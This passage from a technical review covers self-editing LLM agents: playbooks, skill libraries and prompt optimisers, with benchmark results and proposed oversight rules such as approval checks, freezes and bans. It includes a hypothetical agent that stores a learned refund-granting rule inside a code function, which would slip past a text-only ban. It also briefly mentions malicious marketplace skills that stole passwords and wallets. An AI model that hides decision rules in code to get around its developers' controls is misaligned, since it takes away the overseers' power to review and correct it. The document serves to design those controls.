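Pham and colleagues replaced the tags with an experiment. They sorted each playbook's entries into eight blocks by topic. On each practice task, the scaffold included or left out every block at random, with equal probability. The effect of block *j* is then the difference in average success:

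*θ*ⱼ = E[*y* | *z*ⱼ = 1] − E[*y* | *z*ⱼ = 0]

Here *y* is the score on a task, and *z*ⱼ is 1 if the block was in the prompt and 0 otherwise. Because inclusion is random, the tasks with a block are comparable to the tasks without it. The method keeps blocks that appear to help, up to 40% of the playbook's length. It then tests the shortened playbooks, the originals and no playbook on fresh practice tasks, and uses whichever scores best.

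This raised ACE's average to 67.2%, and the score never fell more than 0.8 points below that of an agent with no playbook. A much simpler check, which used scores on practice tasks to pick the best of the three complete playbooks or none, averaged 66.1%, though its worst loss was 5.4 points. Either check would work as an approval rule before a freeze, without a person having to read the entries.

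Nguyen and colleagues also recommend testing guidance on separate practice tasks before accepting it. On WebShop, their system rejected all the guidance the agent wrote and kept the original instructions, which avoided a loss. On ALFWorld, the check made little difference, with 67.3% success with it and 66.7% without it.

Such checks also depend on practice tasks that resemble the real ones. When Pham and colleagues tested their method with Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, it chose cheatsheets that lowered two of the three models' scores by 4.5 and 7.1 points compared with using none. They attribute this largely to the practice tasks, which came from a different part of the benchmark.

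## Voyager, SkillWeaver and Agent Skill Induction: libraries of self-written programs

A playbook entry helps only if the model reads it and follows it correctly. An agent can instead turn what it has learned into a program. The shop agent, for instance, could replace its note about pages with a function, `count_orders(month)`, which opens the order list, clicks through every page and returns the total.

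The agent builds a library of such functions by writing the code, running it, checking that it did the job, and storing it with a short description. On later tasks, the scaffold finds functions with relevant descriptions, and the model can call them or use them to build larger ones. In 2025, these libraries raised success rates on a standard web benchmark by 7 or 8 percentage points. With newer models this gain is less reliable, and the clearest benefit is often lower cost.

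### Voyager: a library built in Minecraft

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) introduced the method in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft better and better tools. The game sets no goal, so GPT-4 sets the curriculum, proposing each new task based on the agent's belongings, surroundings, and past successes and failures.

GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, with the five most relevant stored functions in its prompt. The scaffold runs the program and returns any errors. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and the error message led it to craft a wooden axe instead. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests a correction. The program enters the library only after passing this self-verification. After four failed rounds, the agent asks for another task.

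Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the baselines. It made an iron tool after 21 rounds on average, while AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into subgoals, needed 135. ReAct and Reflexion never made even a wooden tool. But the researchers had to adapt all three baselines from text tasks, and none had Voyager's curriculum.

The skill library contributed little to Voyager's early speed. Without it, Voyager still made an iron tool after 29 rounds, which preserved 106 rounds of its 114-round lead over AutoGPT. The library mattered more later. Without it, discoveries levelled off and none of three runs produced a diamond tool, compared with one of three with it. Other components had a larger effect on the number of items found, which fell by 93% with a random curriculum and by 73% without self-verification.

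### A finished library in a new world

The researchers then took the finished library into a new Minecraft world, emptied the agent's inventory, and gave it four tasks it had not seen. They also gave the library to AutoGPT. Each agent had three attempts at each task, each of up to 50 rounds. The table shows the average number of rounds, with successes in brackets.

| Task | Voyager, no library | Voyager with library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
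|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 36 (2 of 3) | 19 (3 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 30 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 27 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | none |
| Compass | 26 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |

AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts without the library and succeeded in four with it. This is the cleaner evidence for frozen guidance, because AutoGPT cannot add functions. Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library, so the library mainly saved it time, cutting the number of rounds by about a third. Three attempts per task is a small sample, but the library reduced the number of rounds on all four tasks.

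### SkillWeaver: practise first, then freeze

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to websites. Its agent explores each site before the test, without seeing the test tasks. GPT-4o proposes a skill to learn, such as identifying a pill from its markings on a medical website, and tries it. If a model judges the attempt successful, GPT-4o turns the actions into a Python function. The scaffold then tests the function, using invented inputs if the function needs any, and GPT-4o fixes the bugs. The library is complete after 160 rounds of practising and testing on each site.

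Agent Skill Induction (ASI), described below, learns during the test instead. These are the main results for both systems:

| System and acting model | Test | No library | With library | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver, GPT-4o | WebArena | 22.6% | 29.8% | 7.2 | 32% |
| SkillWeaver, GPT-4o-mini | WebArena | 9.2% | 14.1% | 4.9 | 53% |
| SkillWeaver, GPT-4o | Four live websites | 40.2% | 56.2% | 16.0 | 40% |
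| ASI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | WebArena | 32.7% | 40.4% | 7.7 | 24% |

The relative gains are calculated from the success rates in the table because the percentages in the SkillWeaver paper are inconsistent. The 16-point gain on live websites amounts to nine more successful tasks out of 57.

GPT-4o-mini did better with functions that GPT-4o had written, so a stronger model's library can help a weaker one. Its relative gain was larger than GPT-4o's, but its gain in points was smaller, and it still did much worse with the library than GPT-4o did without it. A model can also choose the wrong function or give the right one bad input. Even GPT-4o, looking for a cookie recipe without nuts, called the right search function but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned nothing.

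Zheng and colleagues measured the gains from SkillWeaver's frozen library but did not compare it with one that kept growing during the test. *SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested five rounds of learning on WebArena and found that SkillWeaver's score levelled off after about two.

### Agent Skill Induction: new functions during the test

Agent Skill Induction (ASI) comes from Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, whose comparison with AWM also showed that AWM's gain shrank on a newer model. In ASI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet starts the test with an empty library. After each task that a model judges successful, Claude writes one or more functions that combine several of its steps, and it can call them on later tasks. ASI scored 40.4% on WebArena, 4.1 points above AWM with the same model.

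Functions also reduce the number of steps in long tasks. In one case, a user who had moved house asked the agent to change both the billing and the shipping address. The plain agent ran out of its 50 steps, and the agent with AWM's written routines took 27. ASI needed four, because it had one function for opening the address settings and another for filling in an address.

The researchers compared a fixed library with one whose functions the agent could add to and revise as it worked. They started both with functions the agent had learned on simulated sites and tested them on real sites of the same kind, with ten tasks per site.

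| Website | Plain agent | Fixed library | Growing library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (shopping) | 80.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Reddit | 40.0% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Google Maps | 63.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Freezing the library did not lower the success rate, and letting it grow saved only 0.2 to 0.4 steps per task. The agent may have had too few tasks to learn much, but that small saving is the only support these results give to the paper's statement that updating the functions improves performance on new sites.

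### What running the code proves

A faulty program, unlike a faulty note, often fails as soon as the scaffold runs it. ASI therefore tests new functions by replaying each task with them in place of the original actions.

To keep the replay a fair test, ASI removes the steps after the last function call and makes the agent finish the task from whatever page the functions have reached. In one task, the agent opened a shop's reviews, searched for "satisfied" and reported the answer, 2. Replaying that last step would give the answer 2 even if both new functions had done nothing. ASI stores a function only if the agent used it, the page changed when it ran, and a model judges the finished task successful.

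An experiment on the shopping site suggests that this check matters more than using code. The agent solved 32.6% of tasks with unchecked written routines in its prompt, and 39.0% with functions that had passed the check and been rewritten as plain text. When it could call the functions directly, it solved 40.1%, or about two more of the 187 tasks. In the paper's main results, the agent solved 34.8% with unchecked routines, so checking probably adds between 4 and 6 points. Developers who prefer readable notes to code might keep most of ASI's gain by testing each procedure as a program and storing it as text.

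But replaying a task is often impossible outside a simulator. For example, an agent that has just bought cat food would have to buy it again to test its new function. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the replay step from ASI for this reason. ASI then did worse on simulated science experiments, especially early on, because broken functions entered the library.

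Their own system, SpeedRunner, does not use replays. After every ten tasks, a coding agent searches the records of past attempts for signs of trouble, then adds, rewrites or deletes functions. In a survival game called Crafter, the agent found that a function for travelling to resources kept returning "not found", so it added a search of the surrounding area. SpeedRunner did better than either version of ASI on the science tasks. The drawback is that a bad function may spoil real tasks before the agent repairs it.

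### When the website changes

A function for using a website depends on details of the page that a redesign can change. When SkillWeaver's pill function was tested, for example, the page had several matches for "Search", so GPT-4o identified the right button by the labels that control its styling. That fixed the bug, but the function would fail if the site's designers renamed those labels.

He and colleagues tested SkillWeaver on WebArena under this kind of change, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the agent. Its success rate fell from 29.1% to 24.7% when they shuffled hidden labels on the pages, and to 25.3% when they added random delays. It fell to 26.5% when they repeated the test a week later on the same simulated sites, so some of the 4.4-point loss from shuffling may be ordinary variation. They did not report results for a plain agent under the same changes.

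Their own system lost only 2.1 points when the labels changed. Its functions refer to "the search input" by description, and a small vision model finds it on the current page. The full system also retrains the acting model, but it beat SkillWeaver even without retraining, scoring 34.7% on the unchanged sites. ASI is partly protected in a similar way, because its search function takes the search box's current identifier as an input. That may help explain why it worked on Target, though a sorting function built for a drop-down menu was useless there because Target sorts items in a sidebar. The agent usually recognised such functions as unsuitable and ignored them.

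*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested learned skills on 355 tasks while changing the site's version or theme, the hidden structure of its pages, or the conditions during the task. The success rate fell, and the skills' functions failed more often. Pop-ups that blocked the agent's actions were the most harmful. A program written to click a button keeps trying to click it when a pop-up is in the way, whereas a model looking at the page can close the pop-up first.

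Written memories can go out of date in the same way. *SKILL.nb* (2026) built memories on version 15 of GitLab, a site for software projects, then reused them unchanged on versions 16 and 18.9. In the baseline memory systems, the old memories lowered performance, often because they included button identifiers that had since changed.

### Libraries on current models

Like AWM, ASI has not improved results for newer models. Hajimiri and colleagues found that ASI scored 2.0 to 3.8 points below a plain agent with more steps on WebArena, across three models. With Gemini 3 Flash, ASI scored 41.0%, about the same as a plain agent with the same number of steps. On office software, Qwen 3.6-27B solved 48.5% of tasks with ASI and 55.6% without it.

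SpeedRunner's results are better, at least with GPT-5.4-mini, which both wrote and used the functions. On BabyAI, a grid world where the agent fetches one object and then walks to another, success rose from about 67% to nearly 100%, and the agent produced about an eighth as much text. The agent was tested on separate tasks with the library as it stood at the time, so freezing the library at deployment would preserve this gain.

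But an agent with a stronger model can do worse if it relies too much on code. With Gemini 3 Flash, SpeedRunner did significantly worse on all three benchmarks than an agent that revised a page of written advice. On Crafter, SpeedRunner's functions had replaced 94% of the calls to the model. The functions took little compute to run, but they could not respond to a sudden attack as flexibly as the model could.

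In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two models in three domains and found that agents did nearly as well on average without a skill library when they kept their earlier context and feedback. As with AWM, a ban on writing skills might then lower performance only slightly if the agent could still see its past work.

### Is a stored function an instruction?

A total ban would remove the library but could still let an agent write code. SkillWeaver's plain agent controls the browser with short Python programs and then discards them, so the 7.2-point gain comes from keeping functions for later. People could supply some of these functions instead. Official interfaces for WebArena's sites worked about as well as SkillWeaver's functions on the forum and the shop, and better on GitLab and the map. The agent would also lose the savings from functions, which were large for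 SpeedRunner.

A deployment freeze suits SkillWeaver, which already stops writing functions before the test, but it makes maintenance harder. *DRIVE* (2026) has the agent patch a function when a button moves. Under a freeze, developers would have to make that repair themselves. Chen, Zhou and Li improved success with old functions without changing the library, using a scaffold that checks which actions are possible on the current page before the agent chooses one.

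An approval rule is easier to apply to code than to advice, because a test can run the code. *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a curator, separate from the acting agent, to run tasks with and without each proposed change and review the difference. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) makes reliable functions harder to change and reverses any reorganisation that fails its tests. Such tests cover only some cases, so a person may still need to read the functions. A person could realistically read SpeedRunner's library on Crafter, which averaged 22 functions, but hardly Voyager's, which averaged 1,077 on the same game.

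The approval rule should also cover functions from other sources, since sharing libraries between agents can also spread malicious code. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a marketplace for agents and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

If developers protect an agent's core instructions from its own edits, the agent can still write to its library, unless the developers count a function as an instruction. Whether a function is an instruction or only a tool is arguable. Jiang and colleagues define a skill as including when to use it, what steps to take and when to stop, with the steps in prose or code. They reserve "tool" for a single operation that makes no decisions, such as one web search. In ASI, the scaffold also puts the library into the model's input, so the model reads the agent's own descriptions much as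 it would read a note.

The stronger reason to count functions as instructions is that they can make decisions. The customer service agent that learned to grant refunds for high ratings could store that rule in a function, `resolve_complaint()`, and the model could then issue refunds without reading the rule. A ban that covered only text would allow this. Banning all code would go too far, because agents write throwaway scripts as part of ordinary work. A sensible ban would cover text and any function that the scaffold saves for a later task.

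## SkillsBench: instructions written by people against instructions written by the agent

ExpeL tested human-written instructions only on a small scale, with a single list of rules. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. Skills that people had selected and checked raised the average success rate by 16.6 percentage points. Agents that wrote their own skills did 8 to 12 points worse than agents with none. Because they wrote those skills before attempting any task, the result is weak evidence about what agents could learn from experience.

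### What good skills add

A skill in this benchmark is a folder with a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material. The 87 tasks cover eight domains, including finance, cybersecurity, office work and natural science. Li and colleagues estimate that 81 of the tasks would take a specialist an hour or more. Each task runs in an isolated environment, and a program checks the result.

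The researchers tested 18 pairings of model and scaffold, such as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. Each pairing attempted every task three times without skills and three times with the curated skills. The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pairing improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1.

In one task, agents had to use US government records to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they succeeded 1.9% of the time. The curated skill specified the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and included the function calls for fitting it, which raised the success rate to 68.5%.

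The skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6), where models already know more of the usual procedures. The skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because a generic recipe replaced a better approach the agent would have found by itself. The five tasks with the longest skill documentation gained only 0.7 points on average, while the others gained between 14.5 and 21.5, depending on length.

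The 16.6-point average is probably higher than developers should expect on ordinary work. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they took skills from the top quarter of a quality scale. Li and colleagues also barred skills from containing the answer to a particular task, but Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, argue that many skills come close to doing so. For a similar flooding task, three skills together give the data service to call, the web address of the flood thresholds, and code for counting the flooding days.

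It is also unclear how much of this text people wrote themselves. The review process screened the task descriptions for AI-written text, but skills only had to be correct, consistent and useful for similar tasks, so some contributors may have had a model draft theirs. "Human-curated" is therefore a safer description than "human-written", and the result is evidence for the value of human checking at least as much as for the value of human authorship.

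### What happened when agents wrote the skills

Li and colleagues tested self-written skills on three of the 18 pairings. In the first session, an agent read the task, looked through its files and wrote one or more skills. They instructed the agent not to solve the task and gave it no help except Anthropic's guide to writing skills. In the second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with the new skills but without the first agent's reasoning.

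| Scaffold and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

To find out why self-written skills did so badly, the researchers audited a dozen attempts, mostly ones where results differed widely between conditions. With Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of 12 attempts showed no sign that the agent had looked at its skills.

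That explains why the skills didn't help, but not why scores fell. An agent that never opens its skills should score about the same as an agent without any. Perhaps agents opened their skills more often outside the audit, or something else about these runs lowered the scores. Missing results may explain part of the drop. Eight of the 261 Gemini attempts and three of the 261 Codex attempts have no score. If the researchers counted these as failures, that would account for up to 3.1 points of Gemini's loss and up to 1.1 points of Codex's.

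Claude Code sometimes wrote skills instead of doing the task. In one case, the agent had to convert a 3D model to another file format. While writing the skill, it produced a correct file and checked it, but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The log ends while the agent is still writing the skill, so the attempt failed.

Agents that did open their skills sometimes trusted them too much. For a task about a 3D scan, a self-written skill stated that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Two later attempts ran the script without checking it and reported a mass that was off by a factor of about 1,000. The curated skill warned against this assumption. The example is arguable, though, because the maintainers changed the test ten days later to accept the millimetre reading as well.

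The clearest success for a self-written skill came on a task to fix a web page whose layout jumped around. In the skill, the agent listed the components at fault and the page elements that the checking program inspects. The next agent succeeded with this skill, whereas the agent with the curated skill failed. But this was not really learning either, because the details were specific to one page and would be of little use on another.

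### Why an earlier version found no loss

*SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) reports that an earlier version of SkillsBench found no measurable difference from self-written skills. The benchmark's original framework could run only one continuous session, so the agent presumably wrote its skills and solved the task in the same context, where it could use what it had learned from reading the files even if it never reopened the skill. In the current version, the second agent starts afresh and must find and open the skills to benefit from them.

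That is a fairer test of the text itself, but the change may not explain the whole difference. The benchmark's tasks have also changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

In both versions, the agent wrote its guidance before trying the task and seeing what went wrong. Unlike the ExpeL experiments, SkillsBench tests whether a model can write useful procedures in advance. A deployment that let agents learn from their work could do much better.

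*FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, has the same limitation. Its agents had to write a skill, reload it and solve the task within 12 turns, and the skills usually didn't help. The paper suggests that skills might become useful if agents could test and correct them over many tasks, but it didn't try this.

### Rewriting the skill before the real attempt

Other researchers have had more success by improving the skills before testing them. SkillAxe, a system by Gautam and colleagues, runs the agent with and without a skill and compares the results. A model then judges whether the skill helped, whether it applied to the right task, whether the agent followed it, and whether it covered the likely ways of doing the task. The model rewrites the skill without seeing the correct answer or the benchmark's tests.

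SkillAxe tries to avoid changing good instructions that the agent ignored. Suppose a skill calls for a yellow background and the agent picks the wrong shade. If the skill gave an exact colour code, SkillAxe attributes the error to the agent and keeps the rule. If the skill specified only "yellow", SkillAxe attributes the error to the rule and adds the code.

OpenSkill, from Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OPENSKILL*, searches the web for documentation and writes both a skill and a set of tests based on what it finds. It tries the skill on the task and revises it for up to three rounds, then freezes it before the real attempt. *Skill∞* (2026) optimises skills automatically from a generic starting point. All three systems were tested on some version of SkillsBench:

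| Source and model | No skills | Written in one pass | Improved automatically | Human-curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautam and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.7% | 32.5% | 41.6% | 51.9% |
| Yan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.5% | 23.9% | 43.6% | 44.5% |
| Yan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 32.2% | 42.1% | 44.8% |
| *Skill∞* | 45.5% | 42.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

With skills written in one pass, the agent scored between 2.6 points lower and 7.2 points higher than it did without skills. The losses of 8 to 12 points in the main SkillsBench experiment therefore look unusually large. After improvement, the automatic skills came close to the curated ones in two rows and beat them in another. *SkillAlchemy* (2026) also found the two kinds nearly equal. Its automatic skills averaged 55.8% over four pairings, 1.5 points above the curated ones.

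SkillAxe's result depends heavily on the scoring method. It closed 47% of the gap between one-pass skills and curated ones by the pass rates in the table, and 67% when an AI grader, rather than the benchmark's tests, judged the finished work. But when Gautam and colleagues averaged the scores with partial credit, one-pass skills scored 25.8%, SkillAxe 27.3% and curated skills 46.0%, so SkillAxe closed only about 7% of the gap. With margins of error above 8 points, its advantage over one-pass skills could easily be chance.

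OpenSkill's result is stronger, but it could search the web and the competing methods could not, so its advantage came partly from documentation that other people had written. Its own tests agreed with the real ones on only 61% of tasks. More revision did not always help. On SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning, OpenSkill scored 82.7% with up to three rounds of revision but 78.0% with up to ten, below the 81.6% the agent scored without skills.

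SkillAxe and OpenSkill let the agent work on the test task before its scored attempt, which resembles Reflexion more than ExpeL. Part of their gain may come from information about that task, and a total ban would remove that part.

### A spreadsheet library and a less favourable benchmark

Gautam and colleagues ran a better test of lasting guidance on SpreadsheetBench, a collection of real spreadsheet problems. They built SkillAxe's library of 22 skills from 200 practice tasks, froze it, and tested an Excel agent on 50 other tasks. The agent solved 16% of them without the library and 52% with it.

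That is a gain of 36 points, but it cannot be attributed to SkillAxe's improvements. A library of 69 skills that a model had written in one pass also reached 52%, and the agent passed and failed the same tasks with either library. The benefit of refinement was a shorter library, which would be easier for a person to review.

It is also unclear how the skills produced such a large gain. The reported activation rate was 20.0% for the one-pass library and 35.8% for SkillAxe's. If this rate is the share of tasks on which the agent opened a skill, it used the one-pass skills on only about ten of the 50 tasks, yet it solved 18 more than before. The list of skill names and descriptions may have helped even when the agent didn't open a skill. A replication with more tasks would settle whether the gain is real.

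Automatically generated skills gave almost no benefit on SkillGenBench, a benchmark from *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Five methods, each using six different models, wrote skills from code repositories and long documents. The same model, MiniMax-2.5, then used all of these skills on 187 tasks. On the code tasks, the methods averaged between 10.8% and 14.4%, compared with 13.8% without skills. On the document tasks, they averaged between 21.4% and 25.0%, compared with 23.4% without skills. The margins of error were about 5 points, so most of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

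The way Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark suggests that agents lacked feedback when they wrote their own skills. For each candidate task, a model wrote a reference skill and revised it using the results of the task's tests. Zhou and colleagues kept the task only if an agent could then solve it with that skill. So a model can write a skill that works on these tasks when it learns which tests it failed. The reference skills had an advantage because they were revised using the same tests that were later used to judge them, but the contrast still fits the pattern in ExpeL and ACE, where good feedback mattered more than the act of writing.

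### When the agent has to find the right skill

In most SkillsBench experiments, the agent starts with a few skills chosen for the task. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent in real use has to choose from whatever library its owner has installed. Liu and colleagues tested this by collecting 34,198 public skills and having agents search them.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
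|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills supplied | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes them | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Same search, then the agent rewrites what it finds | 48.2% | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude lost 11.1 of its 15.8 points when it had to search for skills. Even without a search, when Liu and colleagues supplied the curated skills alongside irrelevant ones, Claude opened all the curated skills in only 31% of attempts, and its success rate fell to 43.5%. The rate rose to 55.4% when they told Claude to load every curated skill and included no irrelevant ones. So people need to write good instructions and put them where the agent will use them.

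Self-editing recovered much of Claude's loss. The agent made a trial attempt, judged its own work, and combined the useful parts of the skills it had found into new ones. This raised its success rate from 40.1% to 48.2%, although the researchers didn't compare it with an agent that only made a trial attempt. The same process lowered Kimi's rate by nearly 7 points, and it helped Claude only when the collection included human-curated skills. Without them, Claude's rate was 38.4% before rewriting and 37.9% after.

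### Instruction files for code repositories

A simpler way to give an agent instructions is to put a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a code repository. The scaffold loads the file whenever an agent works there. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. A developer can write the file, or the agent can generate it by reading the code.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction files written by developers with files written by models. It tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories that already had developer-written files. The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 points, and the models' files lowered it by 2 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between them was (*p* = 0.038). The difference is about 4.4 points by these averages, although the paper's introduction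 gives 7%. On 300 tasks from more popular repositories, where only model-written files were available, those files lowered the rate by 0.5 points.

The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, so model-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%. The extra work rarely turned a failure into a success. Most of the model-written files contained overviews of the repository, but these didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

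Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, likewise found no effect from developers' files on how often Claude Code and Codex succeeded. With at most 17 tasks, the experiment would often have missed even a large effect. When the agents failed, they usually had the facts they needed but made mistakes in designing or writing the code, which a file about the repository could not prevent. One file's warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes did seem to save time. Claude ran the suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, though on only five tasks.

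Like SkillsBench, these files are a weak test of self-editing because the model wrote them without learning from earlier mistakes. It had only the code to work from. The files also show that instructions written by people don't always produce a large gain. Such instructions added 16.6 points on tasks that required unusual procedures, but perhaps 2 points on ordinary repository work, where a capable agent can discover most of what it needs.

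### How much people could replace, and the work involved

On a known set of tasks, guidance written by people could probably give agents most of what they gain from writing their own. The best automatic methods roughly matched curated skills on SkillsBench, and SteP's expert-written routines had already performed nearly as well as AWM's. But none of these comparisons gave people and agents the same practice attempts and time, so we can't tell whether people's guidance would match that of an agent that learned from thousands of its own tasks.

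SkillsBench took considerable labour to build. Its 142 contributors submitted 400 tasks with skills, and maintainers accepted 87. Each accepted task had at least one 30-minute review, which adds up to more than 43 hours, not counting writing, testing or revision. These figures overstate the work needed for skills alone, because contributors also had to build each task, its solution and its tests. But they leave out maintenance, which would continue for as long as websites, software and company rules kept changing.

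Developers can reduce the work by focusing on what agents can't easily infer. Li and colleagues looked at the ten tasks where curated skills helped most and found that the skills supplied details such as tested default settings, the right data source and the exact output format. *SkillAlchemy* found that its automatically generated skills for media tasks described the overall procedure well but often omitted specific steps and carefully chosen settings at the points where attempts tend to fail. A short skill with those details is likely to be more useful than a complete manual, and it takes less time to check.

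It takes less work to have a model draft the skills and a person correct them before the agent can use them. An approval rule would allow this, and so would a deployment freeze if the work was done before the freeze. A total ban would require people to write the skills themselves, or at least to use a drafting model that had not learned from the agent's attempts. They might need to write only a handful of pages for a shop with one website and a few recurring jobs, but for a general-purpose agent they would have to anticipate thousands of different tasks and make sure the agent opened the right page for each one.

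## Task streams that change: when further self-editing helps and when it harms

The best reason to let an agent keep editing its guidance after deployment is that nobody can predict every task it will meet. In the ACE experiments, an agent that kept adding to its playbook did much better on apps it had never practised with. But a rule that helps with one kind of task can hurt performance on another, and it can replace an older rule that the agent still needs.

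Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* by giving an agent one kind of task, then another, and testing it on every kind after each change. They tested ReasoningBank, which retrieves a lesson from a similar past task, as well as GEPA and Meta-Harness, which rewrite the agent's instructions more directly.

### GEPA and Meta-Harness

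Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a method for rewriting prompts. It starts with a simple prompt and repeats this cycle:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its collection and runs the agent with it on a few practice tasks.
2. A language model reads the trajectories, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and writes a new version of the prompt.
3. If the new version scores higher on the same few tasks, GEPA adds it to the collection and scores it on a separate validation set.

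When the budget runs out, GEPA keeps the prompt with the best average on the validation set. Until then, it also rewrites prompts with a lower average that do best on at least one validation task, because they may contain a useful idea that the leading prompt lacks. On four benchmarks, this approach gained 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the leading prompt.

GEPA rewrote a one-line prompt that asked for a second search query, given a question and a summary of what the first search had found. The new prompt has detailed instructions to search for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the score on HotpotQA, a benchmark of Wikipedia questions, from 38% to 69%. Its average gain over six benchmarks was 12.2 points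 with GPT-4.1 mini and 9.6 with Qwen3-8B. The prompts did not change during the test, so freezing them at deployment would preserve these gains.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent change more than the prompt. The agent rewrites the program that decides what a model stores, retrieves and sees, and it can read the code, scores and full trajectories of every earlier version before it proposes a new one. Access to the trajectories helped a lot on text classification, where the median version scored 50.0% when the agent could read them, 34.6% when it had only the code and scores, and 34.9% when it had the code, scores and summaries.

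The best version scored 48.6% on the classification test, 7.7 points above ACE. On TerminalBench-2, a set of difficult command-line tasks, Meta-Harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, while one of the hand-built scaffolds it started from scored 74.7%, a difference of one or two tasks. Lee and colleagues also used the same 89 tasks to search for improvements and to compute the final score, so the result is weak evidence of how well Meta-Harness would do on new tasks.

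### Four streams of changing tasks

Chen and colleagues built their streams from three benchmarks. In BIRD, the agent answers questions by querying a database. In BFCL, it serves a user by calling functions, such as those of a travel-booking service. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of science experiments. Each stream consists of blocks, each with 50 practice tasks of one kind.

| Stream | Blocks, in order | What changes |
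|---|---|---|
| Topic | Three BIRD databases | The subject matter |
| Workflow | BFCL requests with missing details, then complete requests | The right way to respond |
| Domain | ScienceWorld, complete BFCL requests, a BIRD database | The whole environment |
| Compound | Two BIRD databases, incomplete BFCL requests, complete BFCL requests | Each of these in turn |

The agent ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash. It was told whether it had succeeded at each practice task, but not that the kind of task would change. After each block, the researchers froze a copy of the scaffold and tested it on held-out tasks of every kind in the stream, with eight attempts at each.

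They measured learning within a block, which they call plasticity, as the agent's gain on each kind of task at the end of that kind's own block. If *A*[*t*, *k*] is the accuracy on kind *k* after *t* practice tasks, *B*ₖ is the accuracy at the start, and the block for kind *k* ends after *τ*ₖ tasks, then:

*P*ₖ = *A*[*τ*ₖ, *k*] − *B*ₖ

The loss across blocks has two parts. Interference is how far accuracy on a kind of task falls below the starting level before the agent has practised it, averaged over the tests in that period. Forgetting is how far accuracy falls between the end of a kind's own block and the end of the stream, after *T* tasks:

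*F*ₖ = max(0, *A*[*τ*ₖ, *k*] − *A*[*T*, *k*])

These are the averages over the four streams, in percentage points:

| Method | Gain at the end of the stream | Gain within a block | Loss across blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| ReasoningBank | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Meta-Harness | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

GEPA learned the most and also lost the most. The final gains are much smaller than those in the original GEPA experiments, partly because the conditions were harder. GEPA can use written feedback, but here the agent received only a pass or fail result. Meta-Harness used Gemini 3.6 Flash to propose edits here, while Lee and colleagues had used Claude Opus 4.6.

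A difference of a point or two on a single stream means little, because the starting agent's scores on complete BFCL requests ranged from 77.1% to 79.2% across streams even though its instructions were the same.

### When to freeze

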